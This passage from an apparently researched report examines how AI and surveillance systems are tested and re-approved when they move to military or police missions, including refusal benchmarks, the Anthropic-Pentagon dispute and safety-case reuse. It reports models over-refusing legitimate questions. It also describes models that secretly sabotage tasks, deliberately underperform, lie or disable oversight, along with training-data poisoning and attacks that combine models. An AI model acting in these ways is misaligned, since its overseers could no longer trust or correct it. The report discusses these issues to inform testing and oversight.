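Refusals were rare. Qwen 3 Next 80B refused most often, nine times out of 519 (1.7%), and most of the models never refused. The count may be slightly too high, because it includes any reply that didn't amount to A, B or C. Ordinary military words such as "engage" seemed to trigger some refusals, and Qwen refused some questions about neutral countries. Johns and colleagues point out that even a few refusals matter if they concern detainees or permission to fire, because the user then has to go on without help.

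GPT-5 Mini refused 94.7% of the veterans' questions and none of ARMOR's. EdgeRunner sought questions that would trigger refusals, whereas the Virginia Tech team edited out violent wording to avoid them. Neither figure therefore shows how often the model would refuse in military use. Measuring that would require a representative sample of the questions soldiers actually ask.

### What a count of refusals leaves out

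A model can refuse a legitimate request (a false positive) or give a helpful answer to someone who shouldn't get one (a false negative). Both studies count only false positives, so a model that answered everything, including requests to plan a massacre, would get a perfect score for refusals.

These tests also measure little of whether the answers would help. In EdgeRunner's refusal test, a reply with no typical refusal phrase apparently counts as an answer even if it is wrong. The company measures accuracy separately, with private tests that US military staff can ask to audit. ARMOR does check whether answers are correct, but its questions are multiple choice, with three options. One question describes an attack expected to kill 15 civilians for a "significant" military advantage. The correct option states the rule that the expected harm must not be excessive compared with the advantage.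 A model can choose that option without being able to tell whether 15 deaths would be excessive in a real case, which is what an officer would need to know. ARMOR's average score combines questions like this with administrative ones, such as a question about the paperwork for a general's financial disclosure.

Johns and colleagues acknowledge that their test doesn't cover deception, uncertain sensor data or long-term planning, and they warn against treating a high score as evidence that a model is ready for autonomous use. They conclude that it is too early to use general-purpose models for military decision support without further controls.

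The decision rule from the worked example shows why an army might reasonably want fewer refusals than a public service. Suppose that helping someone with bad intentions is 1,000 times as bad as refusing someone with good ones. A model should refuse if the chance of bad intentions is above about 0.1%. It should therefore refuse a question if one in 100 members of the public who ask it means harm, but answer the same question on a classified network if the figure there is one in 100,000.

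A security clearance vets a person but doesn't ensure that the orders they later receive are lawful. Once a model is on a military network, the greater worry may be an authorised user who has an unlawful order or trusts a wrong answer. Testers could measure resistance to unlawful orders with pairs of requests that differ in one fact, such as whether the soldiers in a trench are still fighting or have surrendered. To pass, a model would have to help with the first request and refuse the second, so one that refused or answered everything would fail.

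### The objection to commercial models in targeting

Khlaaf and colleagues raise the more basic objection that militaries should perhaps not use commercial models for targeting or surveillance at all.

The first concerns the personal data that models absorb in training. An enemy could extract this data from a model, or use the model to draw conclusions about a population. Attempts to remove particular data from a trained model don't reliably work, and can even expose that data.

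The second is vulnerability to attack. Attackers can plant false or malicious material on web pages that suppliers later collect for training, or write inputs that get around a model's restrictions. An attack that works on one model often works on others.

The third is a lack of assurance. Developers of safety-critical systems normally have to document where every part came from. Nobody can do this for a commercial model, which learns from a large share of the public internet and from ratings by workers the military has never vetted. The Navy's chief information officer said commercial models have "inherent security vulnerabilities" and advised against using them in operations.

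A classified network reduces some of these risks, because an enemy can't query a model it can't reach. But an enemy can practise on the public version, and any material planted in the training data would enter the network with the model. The personal-data argument seems stronger as a warning about what enemies could learn from public models than as a reason for the Pentagon not to use them, since intelligence agencies have better sources on most people. The paper dates from October 2024, and models have become much more accurate since then, but their training data is no easier to trace.

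FitzGerald and colleagues draw nearly the opposite lesson from the same mismatch between commercial models and military work. They want developers to specialise models more deeply, by introducing military material earlier in training and redoing the later stages from start to finish. They aim for a closed military model that never refuses and is as accurate as possible. Johns and colleagues would keep commercial models as an option but have buyers test them on military doctrine first. They also suggest a second system that checks the model's output against the rules and passes doubtful cases to a person.

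Testing can address the complaint that nobody has shown these models to be fit for a stated task. It is much less useful against hidden tampering, because a tester who doesn't know which input triggers the bad behaviour is unlikely to find it by chance. Adapted models don't solve the tracing problem either. EdgeRunner built its 20B model on an OpenAI model and its Medium model on one from the French company Mistral, so both start from another company's training data. A military could train a model from scratch, but Khlaaf and colleagues doubt that this would fix the inaccuracy or stop an enemy from extracting data by studying the model's output.

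### "Any lawful use"

The Pentagon's terms for Claude Gov had always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, but allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. In autumn 2025, while discussing a wider deployment, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow the Pentagon and its contractors "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept those two.

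Anthropic's two reasons are of different kinds. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably enough, given how grave a mistake could be. That claim depends on validation evidence, so better models and good tests could eventually make it out of date. On surveillance, he argued that AI makes possible things that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might gather more about Americans than its user intended. Testing could settle whether Claude would gather too much, but the gap in the law is a matter for Congress.

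The Pentagon's main reason was about authority. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused the company of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations and said the military must have access to the models for every lawful purpose. Thayer (2026) makes the case more calmly in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank. Thayer writes that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but that the military faces operational uncertainty if a critical supplier keeps control over lawful uses.

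An account from Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who led the negotiations, supports that worry. He said that Anthropic's leaders had suggested in December 2025 that the military could call the company in real time to ask for an exception. That arrangement would be useless to an air defence crew with a minute to decide, though less of a problem for a surveillance programme that takes months to plan.

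There is a good engineering argument for keeping a supplier's limits in force wherever its product is used. The inquiry into Ariane 5 recommended stating every restriction on a component's use, because the people who reused the guidance unit didn't know what its designers had assumed. Anthropic knows more than the Pentagon about how Claude fails, and Amodei presented the limits as based on that knowledge. But a prohibition gives the company a veto, even though it can't see the classified mission and voters can't remove its executives. The Pentagon could have treated the limit on autonomous warfare as a warning that it had to answer with test results before going ahead. That would have kept the information without the veto, but it wouldn't have addressed the gap in surveillance law.

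### Two courts and two laws

On 24 February 2026, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the Pentagon's terms. On 27 February, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's technology. Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and told military contractors to stop doing business with it, even on work unrelated to defence. Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws.

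In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims on 27 August. The law at issue allows the Pentagon to exclude a supplier if an adversary might sabotage a national security system. Lin held that this means secret sabotage, not an open argument over contract terms. She found that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticising them, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. The Pentagon's intelligence under secretary should have provided the required risk assessment, but Michael wrote it himself while still negotiating the contract. The day after the Pentagon's formal decision, he emailed Amodei that "we are very close here".

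The Pentagon's account of the danger changed during the case. It first warned that Anthropic might alter Claude or shut it off in the middle of an operation. Anthropic then gave unrebutted evidence that it has no access to a model after delivery, and the Pentagon turned to the risk that the company might tamper with a future version before handing it over. Lin answered that many suppliers could do that, and that the record contained no explanation of why the Pentagon's own tests of each new model would not be enough. Those tests might well be inadequate, because hidden tampering is hard to find. But the government conceded that Claude is no riskier than any other "black box" model, so the same concern applies to whatever replaces it.

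MeriTalk points out that the ruling left the Pentagon free to choose a different supplier by lawful means. The ruling therefore protects a company from punishment for insisting on limits, but doesn't require anyone to accept them.

On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington reached a different result under the second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, voting two to one to uphold the Pentagon's decision to exclude Anthropic. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes the phrase "ample support" from the ruling. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that weighing the risks of a new technology was part of the defence secretary's job, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

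Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that, at a hearing in May, Katsas worried that the model was "still unpredictable" and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box". Judge Karen Henderson, who later dissented, saw no evidence of malice and called the decision "a spectacular overreach by the government".

Katsas's concern is close to Anthropic's. The company thought Claude was too unreliable for autonomous killing and did not want the Pentagon to use it for that. The majority treated unpredictability as a reason the Pentagon could refuse to use Claude at all.

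Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. In its petition, the company argues that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not announced a decision by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably grant the rehearing. In three major cases since 2018, the full court has reversed rulings that sided with the executive branch.

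### What other suppliers accepted

Hegseth told Anthropic in February that the Pentagon had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns. In January he had instructed officials to put "any lawful use" into every Pentagon contract for AI services, so a company that wants the business now has to start negotiating from that wording.

OpenAI announced an agreement within hours of the break with Anthropic. It apparently included a "safety layer", which Amodei called "safety theater" in an internal memo that a news site published. He was criticising a rival on the day Anthropic lost its place, so he was hardly neutral. How much protection a safety layer gives depends largely on who runs it. A supplier can keep a filter working on its own computers, but on a classified network the customer may be able to turn it off.

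At the other extreme, EdgeRunner treats every refusal of a legitimate military question as a defect. But it tries to keep requests for illegal activities out of one of its test sets, so it presumably doesn't want its models to help with everything.

Contract terms are also a poor guide to how a model will behave. Anthropic is known for its contract limits, yet the public version of its Claude 4.5 Opus refused 45.1% of the veterans' questions, while the public version of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 refused 95.2%. The versions that suppliers deliver to the Pentagon may behave differently, which is one more reason to test them separately.

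If the law is the only limit, someone at the Pentagon has to decide what is lawful and notice when a user breaks it. Bot Mutiny reports that GAO examined part of this oversight in October 2026. The Pentagon's Responsible AI Working Council did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025, and it has no charter. By February 2026, the month of the break with Anthropic, the Pentagon had filled three of its ten authorised jobs in responsible AI.

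## How a system can be approved again for a new mission

An organisation that moves a system to a new mission could accept all the old test results, discard them and start again, or keep the evidence that still applies and replace the rest. Engineers who work on nuclear reactors, cars and aircraft have developed methods for the third option. Laws and military regulations determine when an organisation has to use one of these methods.

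### Extending a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. For a reactor, one claim might be that the control software will shut it down if it overheats. The evidence might be a set of simulated incidents, and the argument would have to include reasons to think the simulations resemble real incidents.

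In *Safety Cases for Software Application Reuse*, Fenelon, Kelly and McDermid propose a way to extend one application's safety case to another. They tried it on past changes to the shutdown software of Dungeness B, a British nuclear power station.

Suppose an operator wants the software to shut the reactor down at a temperature one degree higher. Physicists have to show that the hotter core is safe, and software engineers have to show that the program still works. If the stored number is the only thing that differs in the compiled program, the old software tests still count. But even a small change, such as from 127 to 128, could make the compiler translate the source code into different machine instructions. The engineers would then need more tests. Fenelon and colleagues call the new material a "delta" on the safety case.

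In this method, engineers first list each change and find the claims that depend directly on it. If those claims still hold, the change is benign, and the engineers write down why. If a claim is in doubt, they modify the system, change the operating procedures or collect more evidence. That response is itself a change, so they repeat the steps, continuing until every affected claim holds again.

One of the Dungeness changes made the software shut the reactor down at a smaller disagreement between its temperature sensors. This could only cause more shutdowns, so it was benign. Another change raised the shutdown temperature. The plant's good record couldn't justify this change, because the reactor had no history of running at temperatures between the old limit and the new one. The most likely solution was to run the reactor for a while under closer monitoring.

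Engineers who extend a safety case to a new mission need to check first which kind of error counted as harmless in the old one. At a power station, showing that a change can only cause more shutdowns is a good safety argument, because a needless shutdown mainly costs money. That argument doesn't work for a change that can only cause more alarms at an armed checkpoint, where a needless alarm might get somebody killed.

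The method also won't reveal a claim that the new mission needs but nobody has made, because it only traces changes through the claims in the old case. Nor does it cover "black box" cases, which rely on failure statistics without examining the program's structure, as most evidence about learned classifiers does. Fenelon and colleagues warn that a change in how often a system meets each kind of demand can invalidate those statistics.

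They also admit they don't know when a series of small changes adds up to a large one. They expect the method to fail when a change conflicts with an assumption that nobody wrote down, which could happen at the first change or after several hundred. Function creep poses the same problem.

### Components that come with their assumptions

ISO 26262, the international safety standard for electronics in road vehicles, lets a supplier develop a component for a car it hasn't seen, which the standard calls a "safety element out of context". The supplier states its assumptions about the car and its use, such as the temperature range or how quickly the driver will respond to a warning. The carmaker must check every assumption against the actual car. If one is false, somebody has to change the car or the component, or show that the difference doesn't matter.

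A supplier of person detectors could do the same. It might list the conditions that cameras are four to eight metres above the ground, that people are upright and not hiding, and that someone checks each alarm before anyone uses force. A police force could compare this list with its own plans in an afternoon.

*A Framework for Software Reuse in Safety-Critical System of Systems* (Warren, 2008) discusses American aviation's scheme for reusable software components. It separates reuse, which developers plan for, from "software salvage", in which they adapt whatever is available. Mobile Fortify, which turned an airport service into an app for street stops, looks more like salvage.

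Leveson and Weiss (2004), in *Making Embedded Software Reuse Practical and Safe*, say the documents should contain the reasons behind each design decision, the assumptions about the environment, links from the system's requirements to its code, and the original analysis of hazards. In one case they describe, the company United Space Alliance put aircraft GPS units into spacecraft. It expected a proven design to need little testing, but the work took far more time and money than planned. Some faults had never shown up on flights lasting minutes or hours but could appear on much longer space missions. Vendors had also left known errors uncorrected because they had "no impact" on existing users. The documents explained how the software worked but often not why it was designed that way.

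Suppliers can list only the assumptions they know about, and a classifier may depend on features of its training images that nobody has noticed. A list is still much better than a sales record, because the next user can find a false assumption on it before anything goes wrong.

### How much use counts as proof?

A "proven in use" argument relies on a long record of operation instead of checking each assumption. ISO 26262 accepts such arguments, but sets a high bar. For the most critical functions, the record must show with 70% confidence that failures occur less than once in a billion hours. If failures happen at a constant rate $\lambda$, the chance of seeing none in $T$ hours is $e^{-\lambda T}$. The required time is the value of $T$ at which this chance falls to 30%:

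$$e^{-\lambda T}=0.3, \quad\text{so}\quad T=\frac{-\ln 0.3}{\lambda}\approx\frac{1.2}{10^{-9}}=1.2\text{ billion hours}.$$

A million cars that each run for 400 hours a year would accumulate the required 1.2 billion hours in three years. The roughly 800 surveillance towers on the US border would need about 170 years of continuous operation. At the standard's least critical level, where the limit is a hundred times looser, the towers would need less than two years.

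These hours count only if the old and new uses are very similar and somebody would have noticed a failure. Both conditions are doubtful for a detector that changes mission, especially since a camera tower keeps no record of the people it misses. The hours are stronger evidence about crashes and lost data, which users notice.

### From a warehouse to a military checkpoint

Suppose a company has used a system of cameras and radar for five years to detect intruders at a warehouse. An army wants to use the same system at a road checkpoint outside a town, to warn soldiers about people and vehicles approaching in a threatening way. The table sorts eight invented pieces of evidence. "Repeat" means that the army can run the same test again under the new conditions, and "discard" means that it needs a different kind of evidence.

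| Evidence from the warehouse | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The server lost no records at ten times its normal load | Keep | Storage doesn't depend on who is in front of the camera |
| Cameras survived laboratory tests of heat, rain and dust | Keep | The checkpoint's weather is within the tested range |
| The system detected 291 of 300 staged intrusions | Repeat | Testers walked up to a fence; attackers may drive, hide or join a queue |
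| Security testers failed to break into the network | Repeat | They imitated thieves, who can't jam radio links as an army can |
| Guards noticed 95% of alarms within a minute | Repeat | Soldiers may have only seconds, and other duties |
| There were two false alarms a night | Discard | The yard was almost empty; the road is full of harmless people |
| The company and its insurer agreed on the alarm threshold | Discard | They assumed that a false alarm costs a guard a short walk |
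| Nobody was hurt in five years | Discard | The guards were unarmed |

The "keep" decisions depend on the details. If the army installs a different server, it has to repeat the load test as well.

The five years without an injury would probably impress a buyer the most, but they are the least useful item on the list because something other than the software kept people safe. Unarmed guards can make many mistakes without killing anyone, so their lack of weapons could hide software errors, as the radiation machine's hardware did.

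The army can replace the false-alarm figure fairly quickly by running the system at the checkpoint for a few days without showing soldiers the alarms, then comparing its output with what they found by their usual methods. If 600 harmless vehicles pass each day, a five-day trial would cover 3,000. If none of them set off an alarm, the army could be about 95% confident that the false-alarm rate is below 1 in 1,000. If one or two did, it would need a longer trial or a higher alarm threshold.

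The army must also show that an alarm at the checkpoint will not lead soldiers to shoot a harmless person, a claim that was not needed at the warehouse. To support it, the army would need rules on what soldiers may do after an alarm, drills in which some approaching drivers are confused or frightened but not dangerous, and an officer with the authority to switch the system off, none of which requires changing the system's code.

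### Testing AI agents for command and control

Unlike the checkpoint system, an AI agent, which is a language model with tools, memory and a goal, may change between tests. In June 2026 the Pentagon announced Agent Network, a set of agents that will continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present options to commanders. It promised rigorous testing.

Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, examined whether current methods could support such a promise. They reviewed 240 documented testing practices and identified eight assumptions behind them, all of which agents weaken. For example, testers assume that they can specify the system's inputs in advance, that repeated trials come from a stable process, and that an operator can supervise the system.

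One assumption is that test results remain valid until somebody declares a change. Richard and colleagues imagine an agent that maintains a picture of ships at sea while officers come and go. The agent passes on its own past inferences along with real observations, and both affect what it does next. Its behaviour can therefore change while the software version stays the same, so nothing prompts a retest. A method that begins with a list of changes, like that of Fenelon and colleagues, would have no declared change to work from.

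Testing each part of a system separately can miss unsafe behavior that appears when the parts are combined. Richard and colleagues cite an experiment in which an attacker combined two models and obtained unsafe outputs 43% of the time, although each model complied less than 3% of the time when attacked alone. An army that adds or replaces one agent in a team should therefore reopen the whole team's approval, even if the new agent passed its own tests.

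They recommend narrower safety claims, because current methods can't support a general claim that an agent is safe for command and control. Testers may be able to support a claim about one role under stated conditions. They borrow this idea from self-driving cars, whose developers declare the roads, weather and speeds that a car can handle. They acknowledge that a battlefield is harder to describe in advance, particularly since an enemy is trying to change it. They also suggest software that blocks certain actions unless a person has authorised them, and repeated runs to measure how much an agent's behaviour varies.

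Some of the evidence has to come after deployment. An army could keep a frozen copy of the approved system, periodically run it on a sample of live inputs, and measure how far the working version has diverged from it. Each approval would have an owner and conditions under which it expires. Nobody has yet established how much divergence is too much, so the first limits would be educated guesses.

The review covers public documents, mostly from the United States, Britain and NATO, so classified programmes may have solved some of these problems. Richard and colleagues also inferred the weaknesses from how agents work rather than from tests, and they left how to measure human supervision for later work. That is a serious gap for anyone changing a system's mission, because supervision often changes the most. They suggest that an army record how often operators reject a recommendation and why,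 since approvals can rise because the system has improved or because approving has become a habit.

### Proposals for defence buyers

Good test methods help only if the purchasing process requires them. In *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, Lugo and Davis (2026) examined the Software Acquisition Pathway, the Pentagon's main process for buying software. They took two imaginary programmes, an AI system that recommends targets and a conventional flight planner, through the pathway's planning phase and assessed whether staff could tell from official guidance what to do.

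The guidance generally worked for the flight planner. For the targeting system, it covered testing explicitly only when staff also consulted supplementary documents. It partly covered data, cybersecurity and traceability, maintenance over the system's life, and human oversight. The maintenance guidance had no clear triggers for retraining a model or authorising it again after a major change in the model, data or operating conditions. Staff could therefore treat a major change as a routine software update.

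Lugo and Davis propose a track for AI within the existing pathway. Programmes would have to document their training data, link each release to the data and model that produced it, and write down what would trigger retraining, a return to an earlier version, or a new authorisation. One person did all the scoring, and both of the programmes scored were invented, so real offices may do better or worse than the guidance suggests. But readers can easily check in the documents that the triggers are missing, and adding them would take little work.

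Pistillo and Stix (2025), in *Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security*, address the behaviour of the models themselves. They work at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for scheming, in which a model pursues unintended goals and hides this. One of their concerns arises from a change of mission. A developer may train a model to protect privacy, and an intelligence agency may then ask it to gather information about people. If the model secretly did this work badly, the agency would find that much harder to detect than an open refusal.

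The recommended tests check whether a model sabotages tasks, deliberately underperforms, lies or tries to disable oversight, and whether the controls meant to contain such a model work. Agencies should write down the results they expect before testing begins. Trials in realistic settings should start with low stakes, few permissions and unclassified information, then widen gradually. If the model behaves in a worrying way, it should go back to the laboratory. Until new guidance arrives, the Pentagon could make each production contract conditional on passing these tests at the prototype stage.

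Pistillo and Stix concede that no test can prove a model reliable, and compare theirs to a background check that looks for warning signs. Apollo has an interest in governments doing more of this testing, but setting the pass mark before seeing the results is sound practice regardless, because a buyer who has already spent a year on a prototype will be tempted to lower it.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act regulates systems largely by their intended purpose, so a change of mission can change which rules apply. The amended text reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) covers suppliers who put AI systems on the EU market even if they are based elsewhere, including American platform companies.

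The Act does not apply to systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so if a company sells a platform to both an army and a police force, the Act applies to the police use. The Act's preamble adds that a military system is covered if someone later uses it for civilian, humanitarian or policing purposes, even temporarily, and that whoever does so must make sure it complies. A police force that borrowed an army's surveillance platform for a football tournament therefore couldn't claim the military exclusion.

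The heaviest duties concern "high-risk" uses, which include many in hiring, credit, border control and policing. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*, notes that an organisation that repurposes another's system for a high-risk use takes on the supplier's duties, which include managing risks, documenting the system, keeping logs, providing for human oversight and assessing whether the system complies. A system that was already high-risk needs a new assessment if its purpose changes in a way the first assessment didn't cover. The original supplier generally has to share the necessary information, unless it had clearly ruled out turning the system to high-risk use.

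This is close to what Fenelon and colleagues would want, because a new purpose can require a new assessment even if the code stays the same. One weakness is that, for most high-risk uses, the organisation responsible assesses its own system. A police force that repurposed a hospital's software would judge its own decision, and regulators could check it afterwards.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026 and also delayed the rules for high-risk uses. According to the National Law Review, the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those for law enforcement, now begin on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. A police force that repurposes a system in December 2026 therefore has almost a year before these duties apply. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives 2028 as the expected date for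 the law to take full effect. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, systems already in use when the duties began were exempt until their design changed significantly, although public authorities had to make theirs comply by August 2030.

### US rules for weapons and civilian agencies

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) contains the main American rules on autonomous weapons. It requires realistic testing against opponents who adapt. After any later change to a weapon, it requires further tests to confirm that the safety features still work. A weapon must also be tested again if machine learning changes how it operates.

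Many autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials before development and again before fielding. A new version of an approved weapon needs another senior review if its algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures are substantially different. These criteria cover most of what changes when a weapon changes mission, but whether a review happens depends largely on who decides what counts as substantially different.

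The directive exempts some weapons from senior review, including semi-autonomous ones and supervised systems that defend bases against sudden or massed attacks. The second exemption seems to cover a Patriot battery guarding a base, although Patriots shot down two allied aircraft in 2003. Exempt weapons still need testing. Breaking Defense reported that the 2023 revision added a flowchart and a working group to help officials through the process, but no major new limits on developing autonomous weapons.

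These rules may be changing. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. That deadline fell on 3 September. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* dates the latest version to January 2023.

The *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026), a U.S. Senate bill, would write planning and oversight processes for autonomous weapons and military AI into law. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes a proposal to require that operators be able to supervise and stop a weapon, and that the system record how it selected targets. Those records would also help reviewers decide whether evidence from one mission applies to the next.

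Civilian agencies follow M-25-21, a memorandum that the White House budget office issued in April 2025. It covers "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such a system before using it, assess its likely effects, monitor it, and give people a way to appeal. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement, for instance if it would seriously obstruct critical work.

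The memorandum doesn't apply to AI in a national security system. The law defines such a system by its function. The definition covers intelligence work, command of military forces and parts of weapons, but not routine administration such as payroll. If an agency moves a platform from managing hospital beds to directing troops, the memorandum's duties end just as the possible harm increases. The Pentagon's own rules then apply, but they have the gaps that Lugo and Davis identified. A companion memorandum on purchasing, M-25-22, has the same exception, so a targeting programme might not have to follow its advice on monitoring, which Lugo and Davis count in the Pentagon's favour.

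### Moves that nobody has to review

The largest gap in the rules concerns software that helps people choose targets but isn't part of a weapon. A European company could adapt a logistics platform for this job, and the adapted version would fall outside the AI Act. In the United States, civilian rules would also stop applying, and Directive 3000.09 might not apply either, because it covers weapon systems. CSIS argues that the Pentagon should treat the whole chain from detecting a target to striking it as a weapon system. That would close much of the gap, but officials would have to decide where the chain begins, since almost any military database might contribute to a strike.

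A weapon can also change category without a software change. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* points out that some weapons can run fully autonomously but are semi-autonomous in the field only because policy requires it. A commander under pressure could create a new mission overnight by changing an instruction, much as Patriot crews did in 1991 when they switched on the automatic mode. The directive might then require a review, but no engineer would have submitted a change that could prompt one.

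Some policing moves could also avoid a new approval. The AI Act's list of high-risk police uses includes tools for assessing evidence and profiling suspects. A camera system that looks for guns doesn't identify people or predict what they will do, so it may not be on the list, even though a false alarm can send armed officers to a school. Adding users or a data source doesn't necessarily count as a change of purpose either. Purpose limitation may restrict use of the data, at least in Germany, but it doesn't require retesting the software.

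Buyers could close some of these gaps through their contracts. A contract could list the conditions the tests covered and require a new review whenever one of them changes. These conditions would include who uses the system, what they may do after an alarm, and who can stop them. A change of instructions would then trigger a review, as would a change of code.

### Is there time for this in a war?

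The strongest objection to reapproval is that soldiers may die while an army waits for it. The Patriot's corrected software, for example, reached Dhahran a day after the attack. Directive 3000.09 lets the deputy defence secretary waive the senior review when the military need is urgent.

Reapproval rarely means repeating everything. In the imaginary checkpoint example, the army could keep some of the evidence, and the most important new measurement took five days. Finding out what the original designers assumed and agreeing who is responsible usually take longest, but armies can do both before a war.

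Staged approval is a reasonable compromise when a mission can't wait for full testing. The army would begin with a few sites and a narrow task, and expand only if the results met a standard set beforehand. This limits the harm from a hidden fault but does not reliably reveal it. Suppose a fault causes one wrongful shooting for every 1,000 days that a checkpoint operates. On average, that would mean one every five days across 200 checkpoints, but only one every 100 days across ten. A two-week first stage at ten checkpoints would therefore have an 87% chance of passing without a wrongful shooting, and the army might then extend the system to all 200 because the trial had gone well.

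Each stage therefore has to measure something more common than the disaster it is meant to prevent. If soldiers catch 50 dangerous false alarms for every one that leads to a shooting, the same two weeks at ten checkpoints would produce about seven near misses. That would be a good reason to stop, but stopping depends on soldiers reporting the near misses and the officer in charge being willing to lose the system for a while.

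Another option is a plan like those Richard and colleagues mention for medical devices, in which a regulator approves a limited range of changes in advance. An army could do this for new sensors that meet set limits, like those suggested for Lattice. It would work much less well for a new kind of target or a new population, because nobody can test those in advance.

Limited approvals should also have an end date, because a temporary system that seems to work soon becomes difficult to remove. An army might reasonably accept a poorly tested defence for a base under daily attack, where few civilians are nearby and the soldiers its errors endanger are also the ones it protects. It would be much harder to justify the same system beside a town, where most of the people at risk from a false alarm get no protection and have no say in whether the army uses it.
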